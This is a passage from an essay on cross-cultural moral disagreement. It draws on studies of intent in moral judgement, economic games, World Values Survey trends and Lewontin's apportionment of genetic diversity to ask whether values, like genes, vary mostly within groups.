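Across all ten societies, intent or motive multiplied by about 5 the odds that an act was judged one point more harshly. The figure was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and 1.5 for eating forbidden food. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba herders of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. If societies in general vary as much as these ten, the multiplier would be between about 3 and 8 in two thirds of them.

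Societies varied only modestly in how much intent mattered to them overall, but more than twice as much in how harshly they judged particular offences. Clark Barrett, who led the research, and Rebecca Saxe point this out in a later paper, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), where they argue against the conclusion that some cultures judge only outcomes.

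A second set of stories was about a man who hit another man for various reasons. People in all ten societies judged him more leniently if he acted in self-defence, or if the other man was blocking his way to a fire he was trying to put out. They disagreed about whether an honest mistake was an excuse. People in Los Angeles excused him almost entirely if he wrongly believed he was stepping in to stop a fight, but people in most other societies did not.

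Madagascar has a clear case of such a rule. People there believe that incest brings failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, whether or not the couple knew they were related, and the whole community has to help repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understood the role of intention in other wrongs. If someone killed a neighbour's chicken by accident, an apology and repayment were enough, while a deliberate killing led to a village assembly and punitive damages. The Malagasy treat incest differently because of what they think it causes, much as a town might quarantine people with a dangerous infection whether or not they meant to catch it.

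Rules about compensation can mislead in a similar way. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of ethnographic records in which 16 of 38 societies demanded the same penalty or payment for some harms, usually killings, whether or not anyone intended them. Such payments are often meant to compensate the victim's family, whose loss is just as great after an accident. People who demand them may still think worse of a murderer than of someone who killed by accident.

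The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that the ten societies understood the stories the same way. Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to everything, including the poisoning of a well, and Sperber suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story took place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. They also find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Barrett replied that differences of interpretation could account for some or even all of the variation.

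Sperber's objection to the Yasawan ratings is strong, but other evidence suggests that Yasawans do judge accidents differently. In an experiment by McNamara and colleagues that Barrett and Saxe describe, indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans did. Prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts changed the Yasawans' judgments more than the other groups'. Yasawans evidently can consider other people's thoughts when they judge, but they may not usually do so. Some Pacific societies discourage speculation about what others are thinking, which would explain both results.

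### Sharing and cooperating

Games played for real money test how people act as well as what they think. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of such games in 15 small-scale societies and found none in which people were purely selfish. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperating with people outside the family.

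People in two Papua New Guinea societies, the Au and the Gnau, sometimes refused offers of more than half. The researchers link this to a local custom that anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver something in return. A Gnau player who turns down 60% and an American student who turns down 10% may both care about fair dealing, but they have different rules about what accepting an offer commits them to.

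The gaps are narrower when researchers compare broad regions. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average. Their offers did not differ clearly between regions, but people's responses to offers did.

The best evidence for shared moral content comes from ethnographic records. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They could tell how people judged such behaviour in 962 cases, and the judgement was favourable in 961. The exception was Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired those who openly took things from others as a show of dominance.

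Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to another 196 societies, using software to count morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor variations by region and by how people made a living.

These results rule out the idea that moralities have nothing in common. They don't show how societies choose when two of the seven conflict, as when an official must either help his brother or treat applicants equally. Two societies could approve of all seven and disagree about every such case. Also, none of the seven is about sex, the topic on which countries differ most.

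People who approve of respecting property can also disagree about whose property they must respect, as the Yasawan attitude to tourist resorts shows. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found a similar tendency among adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies, who generally condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. The societies share that tendency, but it would lead people to different verdicts wherever their authorities disagree.

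People may also agree that an act is right but give different reasons. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, people in collectivist cultures appeal more often to convention, while people in individualistic cultures appeal more often to abstract principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked reasoning from principles as a higher stage of moral development. The review rejects his ranking as ethnocentric and argues that other moralities are just as sophisticated but start from a different view of how a person relates to society.

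### Are countries growing apart?

Patricia Greenfield, a developmental psychologist who has studied Maya families in Mexico for decades, argues that city life and schooling make people more individualistic wherever they spread. If she is right, differences between countries should shrink as their city dwellers come to resemble each other, while differences within each country should grow as its city dwellers become less like its villagers.

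Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that differences between countries have grown. They used 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in every round from 1981 to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' averages were spread. The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions, most for those about tolerance and individual freedom. The standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

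Suppose 5% of the variation in views on homosexuality lay between countries at the start. If disagreement within countries stayed the same, the rise of 141% would bring the between-country share to about 23%.

Much of the change came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest. When the survey first reached Australia, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. On other questions, Western opinion moved while average opinion in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

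To test whether the result came from different countries joining the survey over time, Jackson and Medvedev checked 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not significantly after that. The average trend across all 40 questions was small. We should not assume that countries will keep diverging at the pace of the early rounds.

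Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values, measured on a correlation-like scale, rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Wealth was a stronger predictor throughout, and countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values.

Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. This may still be consistent with Greenfield's theory. Suppose that in every country city dwellers score 6 on some measure of individualism and villagers score 4. A country becomes more divided as it goes from 10% to 50% urban, then less divided as it goes from 50% to 90%. Countries at different stages would therefore show opposite trends. Differences between countries could also grow for a time if some urbanise first, and shrink once the others catch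 up.

Hong Kong is a problem for this defence, because it was already highly urban and well schooled. Hong Kong and Canada had about the same income per person in both 2000 and 2020, and it roughly doubled in both places over that time. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap widened by half. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth affects values differently in different regions, but caution that they have not shown that wealth causes the change. Britain's handover of Hong Kong to China in 1997 may also have contributed.

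Although Hong Kong and Canada grew apart on some questions, they moved closer on the importance of responsibility in children. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who named it as an important quality rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, narrowing the gap from 34 percentage points to 5.

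## What did the study of human genetic variation show?

In a 1972 paper, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85% of human genetic variation lies between people in the same population. Those who hold the shallow view of moral disagreement think values follow a similar pattern. Geneticists have repeated the calculation many times and broadly agree on the figure, but they have argued for decades about what it implies.

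### Lewontin's calculation

In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, Lewontin (1972) argued that people exaggerate the differences between races because they classify each other by skin colour, hair and facial features. We use these traits to recognise individuals, so we notice them more than other traits. To find out whether these traits are typical, he needed genes chosen without regard to whether they differed between races.

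Lewontin found enough published data on 17 genes, nine for blood groups and eight for proteins and enzymes in the blood. Each comes in two or more variants, as the ABO gene does. The data covered between 4 and 70 populations, depending on the gene. He sorted these populations, which included the Basques, the Zulu and the Navaho, into seven races. In an interview quoted in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022), he recalled taking a long bus trip because he was afraid to fly, and doing the arithmetic on the way with a pad of paper and a table of logarithms.

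He needed the logarithms for his measure of diversity, which he took from information theory. If the variants of a gene have frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its diversity is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

This is 0 if everyone has the same variant and 1 if there are two equally common variants. When we pool two populations, the diversity of the pool is higher than the average of their separate diversities, unless each variant is equally common in both populations. The increase measures how much the populations differ.

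The Duffy blood group, which varied more between populations than any other gene he studied, shows how the calculation works. Its average diversity within a single population was 0.597. Pooling the populations of each race raised the average to 0.695, and pooling the whole species raised it to 0.938. The share of diversity within populations is 0.597/0.938, or 64%. The first increase, 0.098, is the diversity between populations of the same race, which is 10% of the total. The second, 0.243, is the diversity between races, which is 26%.

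Most of the other genes varied much less between groups. Averaged over all 17 genes, 85.4% of the diversity was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. Lewontin thought even these figures overstated the differences between groups, because he had given small, isolated populations with unusual gene frequencies the same weight as large ones such as the Japanese.

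He concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". He also thought it was socially destructive, so he saw no justification for continuing it.

The philosopher Rasmus Winther later redid the whole calculation. His paper *Lewontin (1972)* reports at least one error for every gene except the P blood group, though most of the errors were tiny.

| | Within populations | Between populations of the same race | Between races |
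|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin's figures | 85.4% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Winther's recalculation | 85.7% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

The worst errors concerned the enzyme adenylate kinase, and correcting them lowered the share of variation within populations from 85% to 74%. On average, however, the mistakes almost cancelled out. After correction, races differ slightly more from each other than Lewontin reported, but not enough to affect his argument.

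Later researchers have used many more genes and other kinds of genetic marker. Novembre reports that their estimates of the share of variation within populations mostly range from 80% to 95%. The share between races is less certain, because it depends on how researchers group the populations. A study by Barbujani and colleagues put 84.5% of the variation within populations, almost exactly as Lewontin had, but found about twice as much between races as he did. Lewontin had counted Arabs and Hindi-speaking Indians as Caucasians, and acknowledged that separating out some of the groups he had lumped together would have raised his figure for the share between races.

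### The fixation index

Geneticists now mostly use measures based on the fixation index, or FST, as Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2022), in *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, point out. For a gene with two variants, we need only the frequency of one of them in each population. If its average frequency is *p̄*, then

FST = (variance of the frequency between populations) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

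Suppose 30% of people in one population and 70% in another carry a variant, and the populations are the same size. The average frequency is 0.5, and each population is 0.2 away from it, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. FST is this variance divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which gives 0.16. So 16% of the variation is between the populations and 84% is within them.

The calculation is the same as for countries A and B. If we give everyone who carries the variant a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, differences between the groups account for 16% of the variation in scores. Lewontin's measure of diversity would give 12%.

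FST also measures how much more alike two people are if they come from the same population. In the example, two random people from the same population have different variants 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Two random people from the combined population differ 50% of the time, so people from the same population differ 16% less often. Similarly, Lewontin's result implies that two people from the same population have on average about 15% fewer genetic differences than two people chosen at random from the whole world.

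### Telling populations apart

In *Human genetic diversity* (2003), the statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards used the same example to attack Lewontin's conclusion. He accepted that most variation is within populations, but showed that we can still work out which population someone comes from.

With one gene, the best we can do is guess that anyone with the variant comes from the second population and anyone without it comes from the first. We will be wrong 30% of the time.

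Now suppose we look at three genes, all with the same frequencies, and guess the second population if a person has the variant at two or more of them. Someone from the first population has the variant at exactly two genes with a probability of 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%, and at all three with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. We will therefore misclassify 21.6% of people from each population. This assumes that, within each population, having the variant at one gene doesn't make it more or less likely at another.

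As we add genes, the errors soon become rare.

| Number of genes | Share of variation between populations at each gene | Share of variation between populations in the number of variants a person has | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| 20 | 16% | 79% | 3% |
| 100 | 16% | 95% | 0.002% |

With 100 genes, people in the first population have the variant at 30 on average, and people in the second at 70. The standard deviation in each population is only about 4.6, so the two groups hardly overlap. With *k* genes, differences between the populations account for *k*/(*k* + 5.25) of the variation in the count. This share rises with *k* because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to *k*, while the spread within each population grows only with the square root of *k*.

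We can combine the genes in this way because they are correlated across the two populations. Half of all the people have the variant at any given gene. But if someone has it at one gene, they probably belong to the second population, and the chance that they have it at another rises to 58%. Edwards complained that Lewontin had analysed genes one at a time, which misses these correlations.

Edwards also considered the harder case in which we don't know in advance that there are two populations or which one has more of each variant. We can still compare people in pairs and count the genes at which they match. With 100 genes, two people from the same population match at 58 on average, and two from different populations match at 42. The standard deviation is about 5 in both cases, so the pairs fall into two fairly distinct sets, from which we can recover the populations.

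### What they disagreed about

Both calculations are correct. Lewontin asked how much we can learn about a typical gene from a person's race or population, while Edwards asked how well we can identify a person's population from many of their genes taken together.

In the example, if we know that someone comes from the second population, we can guess correctly 70% of the time whether they have the variant at a given gene, compared with 50% if we know nothing about them. As we study more genes, that figure stays at 70%, but our accuracy in guessing someone's population from their genes approaches 100%.

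Lewontin cared about the first question because he thought a racial category should be informative about the people in it. An earlier textbook he wrote with George Gaylord Simpson and Anne Roe shows what he meant with an example about fruit flies. The genetic variance in the flies' number of bristles was about four times as large between three localities as between individuals, so about 80% of the variation was between groups. The book concludes that the flies belonged to distinct geographical races. Human races fall far short of that standard.

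Edwards took "taxonomic significance" to mean that genes can reveal how populations are related, a subject he had helped to found. He objected to a claim in *Nature* that two people from the same group are almost as different as any two people in the world. This is roughly true of a single gene but misleading about whole genomes.

Only a small share of human genetic variation lies between groups. Edwards used the name "Lewontin's fallacy" for inferring from this that we can't tell a person's ancestry from their genes. Edge and colleagues agree that the inference is mistaken, but they deny that Lewontin made it. Lewontin recognised elsewhere that people can be classified by ancestry. But his remark about taxonomic significance was easy to misread, and Edge and colleagues call his brief interpretation of the result incomplete.

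Edwards's argument does not support the seven races either. With enough genes, geneticists can detect very small differences between populations. In 1976, Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse could assign Yanomama people in the Amazon to their villages, or to clusters of villages, more accurately than by chance. Novembre has detected gradual genetic differences across Europe. If every group that geneticists can tell apart were a race, there would be far more than seven. Which grouping we use depends on our purpose, such as tracing migrations or finding a donor for a transplant.

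Edwards also warned against basing people's moral equality on biological similarity, because any difference researchers later found would then become an argument for inequality.

### Comparing two people

Comparing two people is harder than assigning one person to a population. Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Similarities Within and Between Human Populations*, studied how often two people from different populations are genetically more alike than two from the same population. If population made no difference to genetic similarity, this would happen half the time.

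Two people from different populations are sometimes more genetically similar than two people from the same population. How often this happens depends heavily on how many places in the genome are compared. Novembre reports that when Witherspoon and colleagues compared people at 100 places, it happened about 20% of the time. With many thousands, it never happened when the populations came from geographically separate regions.

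Edwards's example shows why classifying people takes fewer genes than comparing them in pairs. With 20 genes, we would assign a person to the wrong population 3% of the time, but a pair from different populations would be more alike than a pair from the same one about 15% of the time (counting ties as half). With 100 genes, the second figure falls to about 1%, which is still hundreds of times higher than the error rate for classification. Comparing two people is noisier because each has their own unusual combination of variants, whereas classification compares one person with the averages of two populations.

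Real human populations usually differ less at a typical gene than the two in the example, so it is more common for two people from different populations to be more alike than two from the same population. Witherspoon and colleagues often found this when they compared people on a set of genes, yet they could use the same genes to classify people by population accurately.

A higher FST between two populations does not always mean that members of one are more distinct from members of the other. *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* compares the Adygei of the Caucasus with the Uygurs of China, and the Maya with the Surui of Brazil. FST was four times as high for the Maya and the Surui. Yet some people in that pair were more similar to members of the other population than to members of their own, which was never true of the Adygei and the Uygurs.

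### What a high within-group share does not imply

Populations can differ greatly in a particular trait even if most of their genetic variation is within them. For example, Novembre cites an estimate by John Relethford that 91% of the variation in skin colour is between populations, roughly the reverse of the split for a typical gene. Natural selection favoured different skin colours in different parts of the world, so the genes that affect skin colour most differ unusually widely between populations.

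As early as 1839, Robert FitzRoy, the captain of the *Beagle*, wrote that most nations differ far less from each other than two people from the same nation can, "colour and hair alone excepted".

The researcher Kaj Sotala gives dog breeds as another example. About 70% of dogs' genetic variation lies within breeds, but a Chihuahua and a Great Dane differ enormously in size. In *Genetic Structure of the Purebred Domestic Dog*, Parker, Kim and colleagues (2004) found that differences between 85 breeds accounted for about 30% of the variation, which matches his figure. They could also assign 99% of individual dogs to the correct breed. Breeds are about twice as distinct as human populations by this measure, but that alone would not produce such large differences in size. Breeders produced those differences by choosing which dogs could mate.

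Selection can have this effect without changing any single gene very much. Suppose 100 genes each have a small effect on an animal's height, and each has a tall variant with a frequency of 0.3 in one population and 0.7 in the other. If the same population has more of the tall variant at every gene, the differences add up, and 95% of the variation in height is between the populations, as in the table. If chance determines which population has more of the tall variant at each gene, the differences mostly cancel out, and on average only 16% of the variation is between the populations, the same as for a single gene.

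Without selection, we should therefore expect most human traits to vary mainly within populations, as most genes do. Edge and colleagues add that if selection favours the same value of a trait everywhere, populations should differ in it even less. They conclude that traits we can predict well from a person's group are unusual. Witherspoon and colleagues similarly expect populations to overlap substantially in any trait that a dozen or fewer genes control. But we can't infer from either argument how selection has acted on a given trait, and Novembre says this is still unknown for many human traits.

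Even for a single gene, a high within-group share does not always mean that two populations have much in common. Two populations might each have ten equally common variants of a gene, with no variant occurring in both. Two random people from the same population would then have different variants 90% of the time. In the combined population, which has 20 equally common variants, two random people would differ 95% of the time. FST is therefore (0.95 − 0.90)/0.95, or about 5%. About 95% of the variation is within the populations, although they share no variants.

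Something like this happens with the HLA genes, which the immune system uses to recognise foreign tissue. They have so many variants that FST stays low, which obscures how much the genes vary around the world. A bone-marrow patient needs a donor with closely matching HLA genes, and Edge and colleagues note that close matches are most likely between people of similar ancestry. In Brazil, people of African descent have highly varied HLA genes, but relatively few register as donors, so patients of African descent may have more trouble finding a match.

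## Does the genetic analogy hold for values?

People who compare values with genes usually reason that most of the variation in values lies within cultures, that groups with most of their variation inside them do not differ deeply, and that cultures therefore do not differ deeply in their values. They use genetics to support the second claim, because many people take Lewontin's result to show that races are not different kinds of human being.

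Surveys support the claim that most variation in values is within countries. Even for questions about sexuality, 69% of the variation in answers is within countries, and for most of Schwartz's values the figure is around 90% or more. But the claim that groups cannot differ deeply when most variation is within them is false as it stands. Most genetic variation in dogs is within breeds, yet Chihuahuas and Great Danes differ greatly in size.

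A more careful version of the argument starts from Edge and colleagues' point that, unless natural selection has pushed populations apart, we should expect most traits to vary mainly within them. By analogy, unless something has pushed cultures apart, we should expect most values, and the moral judgments that rest on them, to vary mainly within cultures. To know whether anything has, we have to look at how people acquire values, which we cannot learn from genetics.

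### Ancient China and the modern United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches the same conclusion without surveys. He thinks ancient China was as different from the modern United States as any culture with a written philosophical tradition. Yet the *Analects*, the sayings of Confucius and his followers, praises honesty, moderation, humility and concern for others. Some American readers find the book trite, which they could hardly do if its morality were alien to them.

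Confucius asked for more respect towards parents and more attention to ritual than most Americans would. But other Chinese philosophers attacked him for it. Mozi argued that we should care no more for our own parents than for anyone else's, and wanted above all for everyone to have food, clothing and shelter. Zhuangzi thought it was fine to go fishing instead of serving the state. The United States has its own libertarians, religious fundamentalists and radical environmentalists. Schwitzgebel concludes that moral outlooks differ more within each of the two cultures than between them.

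He is willing to bet that the same is true of practices such as slavery, conquest and the subjection of women. He thinks that if we looked closely at a culture that seems to endorse one of them, we would find people who rejected it, including some of the slaves and some of the women.

Schwitzgebel's evidence is narrow. Only about seven full-length philosophical texts survive from ancient China, all from a literate elite, and philosophers tend to be remembered for disagreeing with each other. Readers also objected that China and the United States are both large, literate, property-owning societies, and that hunter-gatherers or herders might differ much more. Schwitzgebel accepts that possibility but distrusts many reports about such peoples, because anthropologists have professional reasons to describe a culture as exotic and unanimous. The early explanation of Fore cannibalism as a matter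 of taste partly supports this suspicion.

A bigger problem is that two cultures can contain the same range of opinions in very different proportions. Suppose everyone holds one of two views, that parents come first or that all people count equally. If 90% of one country and 10% of another put parents first, both views exist in both countries, but 64% of the variation is between the countries. If the figures are 60% and 40%, only 4% of the variation is between the countries. We can't learn these proportions from philosophy books.

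Schwitzgebel accepts that how common a view is, and whether institutions adopt it, matters a great deal. His comparison is good evidence against the idea that other cultures have moralities we could not understand, but much weaker evidence about how far apart the values of most people in ancient China and most modern Americans would be.

### Measuring cultures as geneticists measure populations

Some researchers have applied the fixation index, FST, directly to culture. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) asked whether competition between groups could have made humans as cooperative as they are. Such competition can favour a trait only if groups differ in it, so the researchers compared how much neighbouring countries differ in genes and in culture, using the World Values Survey to measure culture.

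Neighbouring groups differ much more in culture than in genes. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reviews this and later research on folk songs, folktales and sharing games, and adds new measurements from several ethnolinguistic groups. It puts cultural FST at about ten times the relevant genetic figures.

This is compatible with the rough match between values and genes, where country accounts for 2–12% of the variation in values and Lewontin found about 15% of genetic variation between populations. Lewontin compared populations from all over the world, including small and isolated ones, while neighbours have usually intermarried for centuries and differ much less in their genes. Migrants bring both genes and values, but their children may pick up the values of the new country, so cultural differences can survive a good deal of mixing.

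A tenfold difference in FST means only about a threefold difference in the gap between averages, because FST grows roughly with the square of that gap. If FST between two neighbouring countries is 0.005 for a genetic trait and 0.05 for a value, their averages are 0.14 standard deviations apart for the trait and 0.46 for the value.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) built a cultural fixation index for countries. The index draws on the answers of 170,247 people from 85 nations between 2005 and 2014, according to *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, which used it to study international business students. Muthukrishna explains in a Nautilus interview, *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, that the researchers treat each survey question like a gene and the possible answers as its variants. For each pair of countries, they calculate how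 much of the variation in answers to each question lies between the two, then combine the results for all the questions.

No country in the study is further than 0.25 from the United States, and distances in general stay below about 0.3. *Human large-scale cooperation* gives a range of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries, although some of the business students came from countries only 0.025 from the United States. Parts of the same country can be up to 0.12 apart. We can translate the index if we treat it as the between-country share of variation for a typical question, with equal groups and bell curves as before.

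| Cultural FST | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Chance that a person from the higher-scoring country outscores a person from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.32 | 59% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 79% |

Muthukrishna infers that most people around the world are more alike than different. Otherwise, he says, some distances would be above 0.5. He imagines a country at 0.7 as a "cultural Galapagos" where people don't love their children and children rule over adults.

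The inference doesn't follow, because FST measures the proportion of variation that lies between groups, not how much people have in common. If nearly everyone in two countries loves their children, answers to that question hardly vary, so the agreement barely affects the index. Two countries could also reach 0.7 without any moral disagreement if the survey asked mainly about language, food and sport. And FST can be low even when groups don't overlap at all, as with the two populations that had no gene variants in common.

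The comparison therefore depends on the choice of questions. Lewontin looked for genes that had not been picked for their differences between races. We cannot pick values at random in a comparable way, and survey designers naturally ask about things on which they expect interesting disagreement. Muthukrishna and colleagues used questions about traits that people probably learn from each other. They could discard 60% of these questions at random without changing the distances much, so the result does not depend on a few odd questions. But this does not show that the whole set is a fair sample of what people value.

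The distances are more useful for comparing one pair of countries with another. China is about as far from Hong Kong as the United States is from Brazil or Switzerland. Qatar, Yemen and Pakistan are far from both China and the United States, which a single scale running from West to East would miss. The index also uses the whole spread of answers in each country, whereas many cross-cultural comparisons use only averages.

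### Cultures on a gradient

A large FST need not mean that people come in distinct groups. Peter Richerson and colleagues had treated high cultural FST as evidence that they do, and therefore that cultural groups could compete and evolve as units. Ross and Atkinson replied in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure* (2016) that customs and beliefs may change gradually over distance, as gene frequencies often do. Sorting people by country will then show differences between countries, even if nothing changes at the border.

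Imagine a long road lined with villages, where average acceptance of divorce on a ten-point scale rises steadily from 3 in the westernmost village to 7 in the easternmost. Within each village, the standard deviation is 2.9. If we draw a border halfway along the road, the western half averages 4 and the eastern half 6, and the difference between the halves accounts for about 10% of all the variation. But the villages just on either side of the border have almost the same average.

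We could test for a gradient by comparing people who live close to a border, or by checking whether nationality still predicts people's answers after accounting for how far apart they live. Distance probably wouldn't explain all national differences. According to Muthukrishna, Hong Kong is about as close culturally to Britain as to China. This reflects more than a century of British rule rather than distance. Jackson and Medvedev likewise found that similar wealth predicted similar values better than geographic closeness did.

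Gradients are a problem for the view that the world is divided into separate cultures, each with its own values. If each culture had its own procedure for combining values, gradients would also make it harder to decide whose values belong in which procedure, since people near a border would have more in common with their foreign neighbours than with distant compatriots. Gradients do not reduce disagreement between distant places. In the example, when only the two villages at the ends of the road are compared, 32% of the variation lies between them, about three times the figure for the two halves.

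### Guessing where someone comes from

Edwards showed that many genes together can identify a person's population even if each gene on its own is a poor guide. The same is true of survey answers.

Suppose two countries are the same size and 10% of the variation in answers to a question lies between them. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve with the same spread, the averages are 0.67 standard deviations apart and the two curves overlap by 74%. The most accurate way to guess people's country from their answers is to assign everyone above the midpoint between the averages to the higher-scoring country and everyone else to the other. This method puts 37% of people in the wrong country.

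More questions help, but how much depends on how the answers are related. In the table, "independent" means that, within a country, a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to another. The last column assumes a modest correlation of 0.3 between any two answers.

| Number of questions | Wrong guesses if answers are independent | Wrong guesses if answers correlate at 0.3 |
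|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 27% |

Correlated answers are more realistic, because people who care a lot about obedience often care about tradition too. An unusually traditional person in the less traditional country will therefore look like a foreigner on most of the questions, and asking more questions of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Even with an unlimited number of questions, we would still guess the wrong country about 27% of the time.

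Correlation between answers has the opposite effect if the differences between the countries don't follow the same pattern. Suppose people who score high on one of the twenty questions tend to score high on all of them, but one country averages higher on ten questions and lower on the other ten. We would then guess a person's country wrong only about 4% of the time, because few people in either country have the other's typical combination of answers.

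Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, tried this with real people, using data on 79,700 respondents in 60 countries from the sixth round of the World Values Survey. They trained a program to tell which of two countries a respondent lived in from answers to up to 189 questions, then tested it on people whose answers it had not seen. When one of the countries was the United States, the program was right 95.5% of the time on average, ranging from 90% to 99% for individual pairs. When one was China, the average was 97.8%.

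The program was much less accurate with only ten questions, each about one of Schwartz's values. It distinguished Americans from Japanese 73% of the time, Americans from Chinese 75%, and Japanese from Chinese 82%. These error rates of 18–27% lie between the two columns of the table for ten questions. Japan and China differed more from each other than either did from the United States, contrary to what a division of the world into East and West would suggest. Wealth and doing good for society were more typical priorities of the Chinese respondents, while having a good time was more typical of the Japanese.

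The figures for the full survey may be too high, because a program can learn to recognise a country by its missing or wrongly coded answers instead of its culture. Liew and colleagues warn about this, and they included questions for which up to 30% of a country's answers were missing. The ten-question results are less impressive but more relevant to values. For those, the researchers also corrected for each person's tendency to rate everything high or low.

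### Recognisable differences and fundamental ones

The questions that best identify a person's country are often not about values. In just over half of the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question for the program was whether people had signed a petition. Someone who has never signed one may care as much about political freedom as any American but live where petitions are dangerous or pointless.

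In most comparisons with China, the most useful question for guessing a person's nationality was about religion, such as whether they believed in God or how important religion was to them. This helps explain why Spain and Sweden were among the countries closest to China, while Malaysia, a neighbour with many ethnic Chinese citizens, was the furthest away. But if two people disagree about divorce only because one thinks God has forbidden it, their disagreement is derived, even if their answers make their nationalities easy to guess.

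The language people speak would identify most people's countries better than any question in the survey, but it would not be evidence of moral disagreement. We may also be unable to tell two countries apart because both contain the same mixture of people who disagree fundamentally. The accuracy of a program that guesses people's countries from their answers therefore measures how distinctive each country's answers are. To find out whether the disagreements are fundamental, we would have to know why people gave those answers.

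As with genes, guessing someone's country from their answers is much easier than guessing their answers from their country. In the example of twenty independent questions, we would guess the country correctly 93% of the time. If we instead used the country to guess whether a person's answer to a single question was above or below the midpoint, we would be right only 63% of the time.

### How values differ from genes

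The careful version of the analogy holds only if nothing has pushed cultures apart. For genes, this is often a reasonable starting assumption, because chance and migration can explain most of the differences between human populations. It is less reasonable for values, because people learn them from each other. Children tend to copy what most people around them do, and adults copy those who are successful or admired. Communities often punish people who break their norms, which can keep a custom in place whatever its merits.

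Learning from common sources can also link beliefs that have little to do with each other. Muthukrishna notes in Nautilus, for example, that people who believe in homeopathy often oppose vaccination, although both involve taking a little of something harmful for protection. If a country's schools, clergy and newspapers promote a set of values, they can shift many values at once, as dog breeders shifted many genes for size.

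But learned differences can disappear quickly. A child adopted from another country at birth keeps its genes but will mostly learn the values of its new home. Opinion in a whole society can change within a generation, as it did in Hong Kong on the importance of responsibility in children. So differences in values between cultures may be larger than the genetic analogy suggests, but less permanent.

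Another difference is that people rarely apply one value at a time. A father deciding whether his grown daughter may live alone might think about obedience, tradition, family reputation, sexual purity and her freedom. Suppose that 10% of the variation in each of these five values lies between two countries, that each difference pushes towards the same verdict, and that the father's verdict is the sum of the five values. If the values are independent within each country, 36% of the variation in verdicts is between the countries. If they correlate at 0.3 within each country, the figure is 20%.

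This could partly explain why countries differ so much more over sexuality than over most of Schwartz's values. If so, measuring values one by one can underestimate disagreement about actual cases. But the differences can also offset each other. If people in one country care more about both tradition and personal freedom, they may view the daughter's plans much as people elsewhere do.

Institutions can turn a small difference of opinion into a large difference in how people live, since a law on polygamy or divorce also binds the minority who oppose it. Genes don't work this way, since a person's blood group doesn't change to match their neighbours'. The size of the majority also affects how people treat dissenters. A woman who wants to leave her husband may attract little notice if half the town thinks that is acceptable, but be shunned if hardly anyone does.

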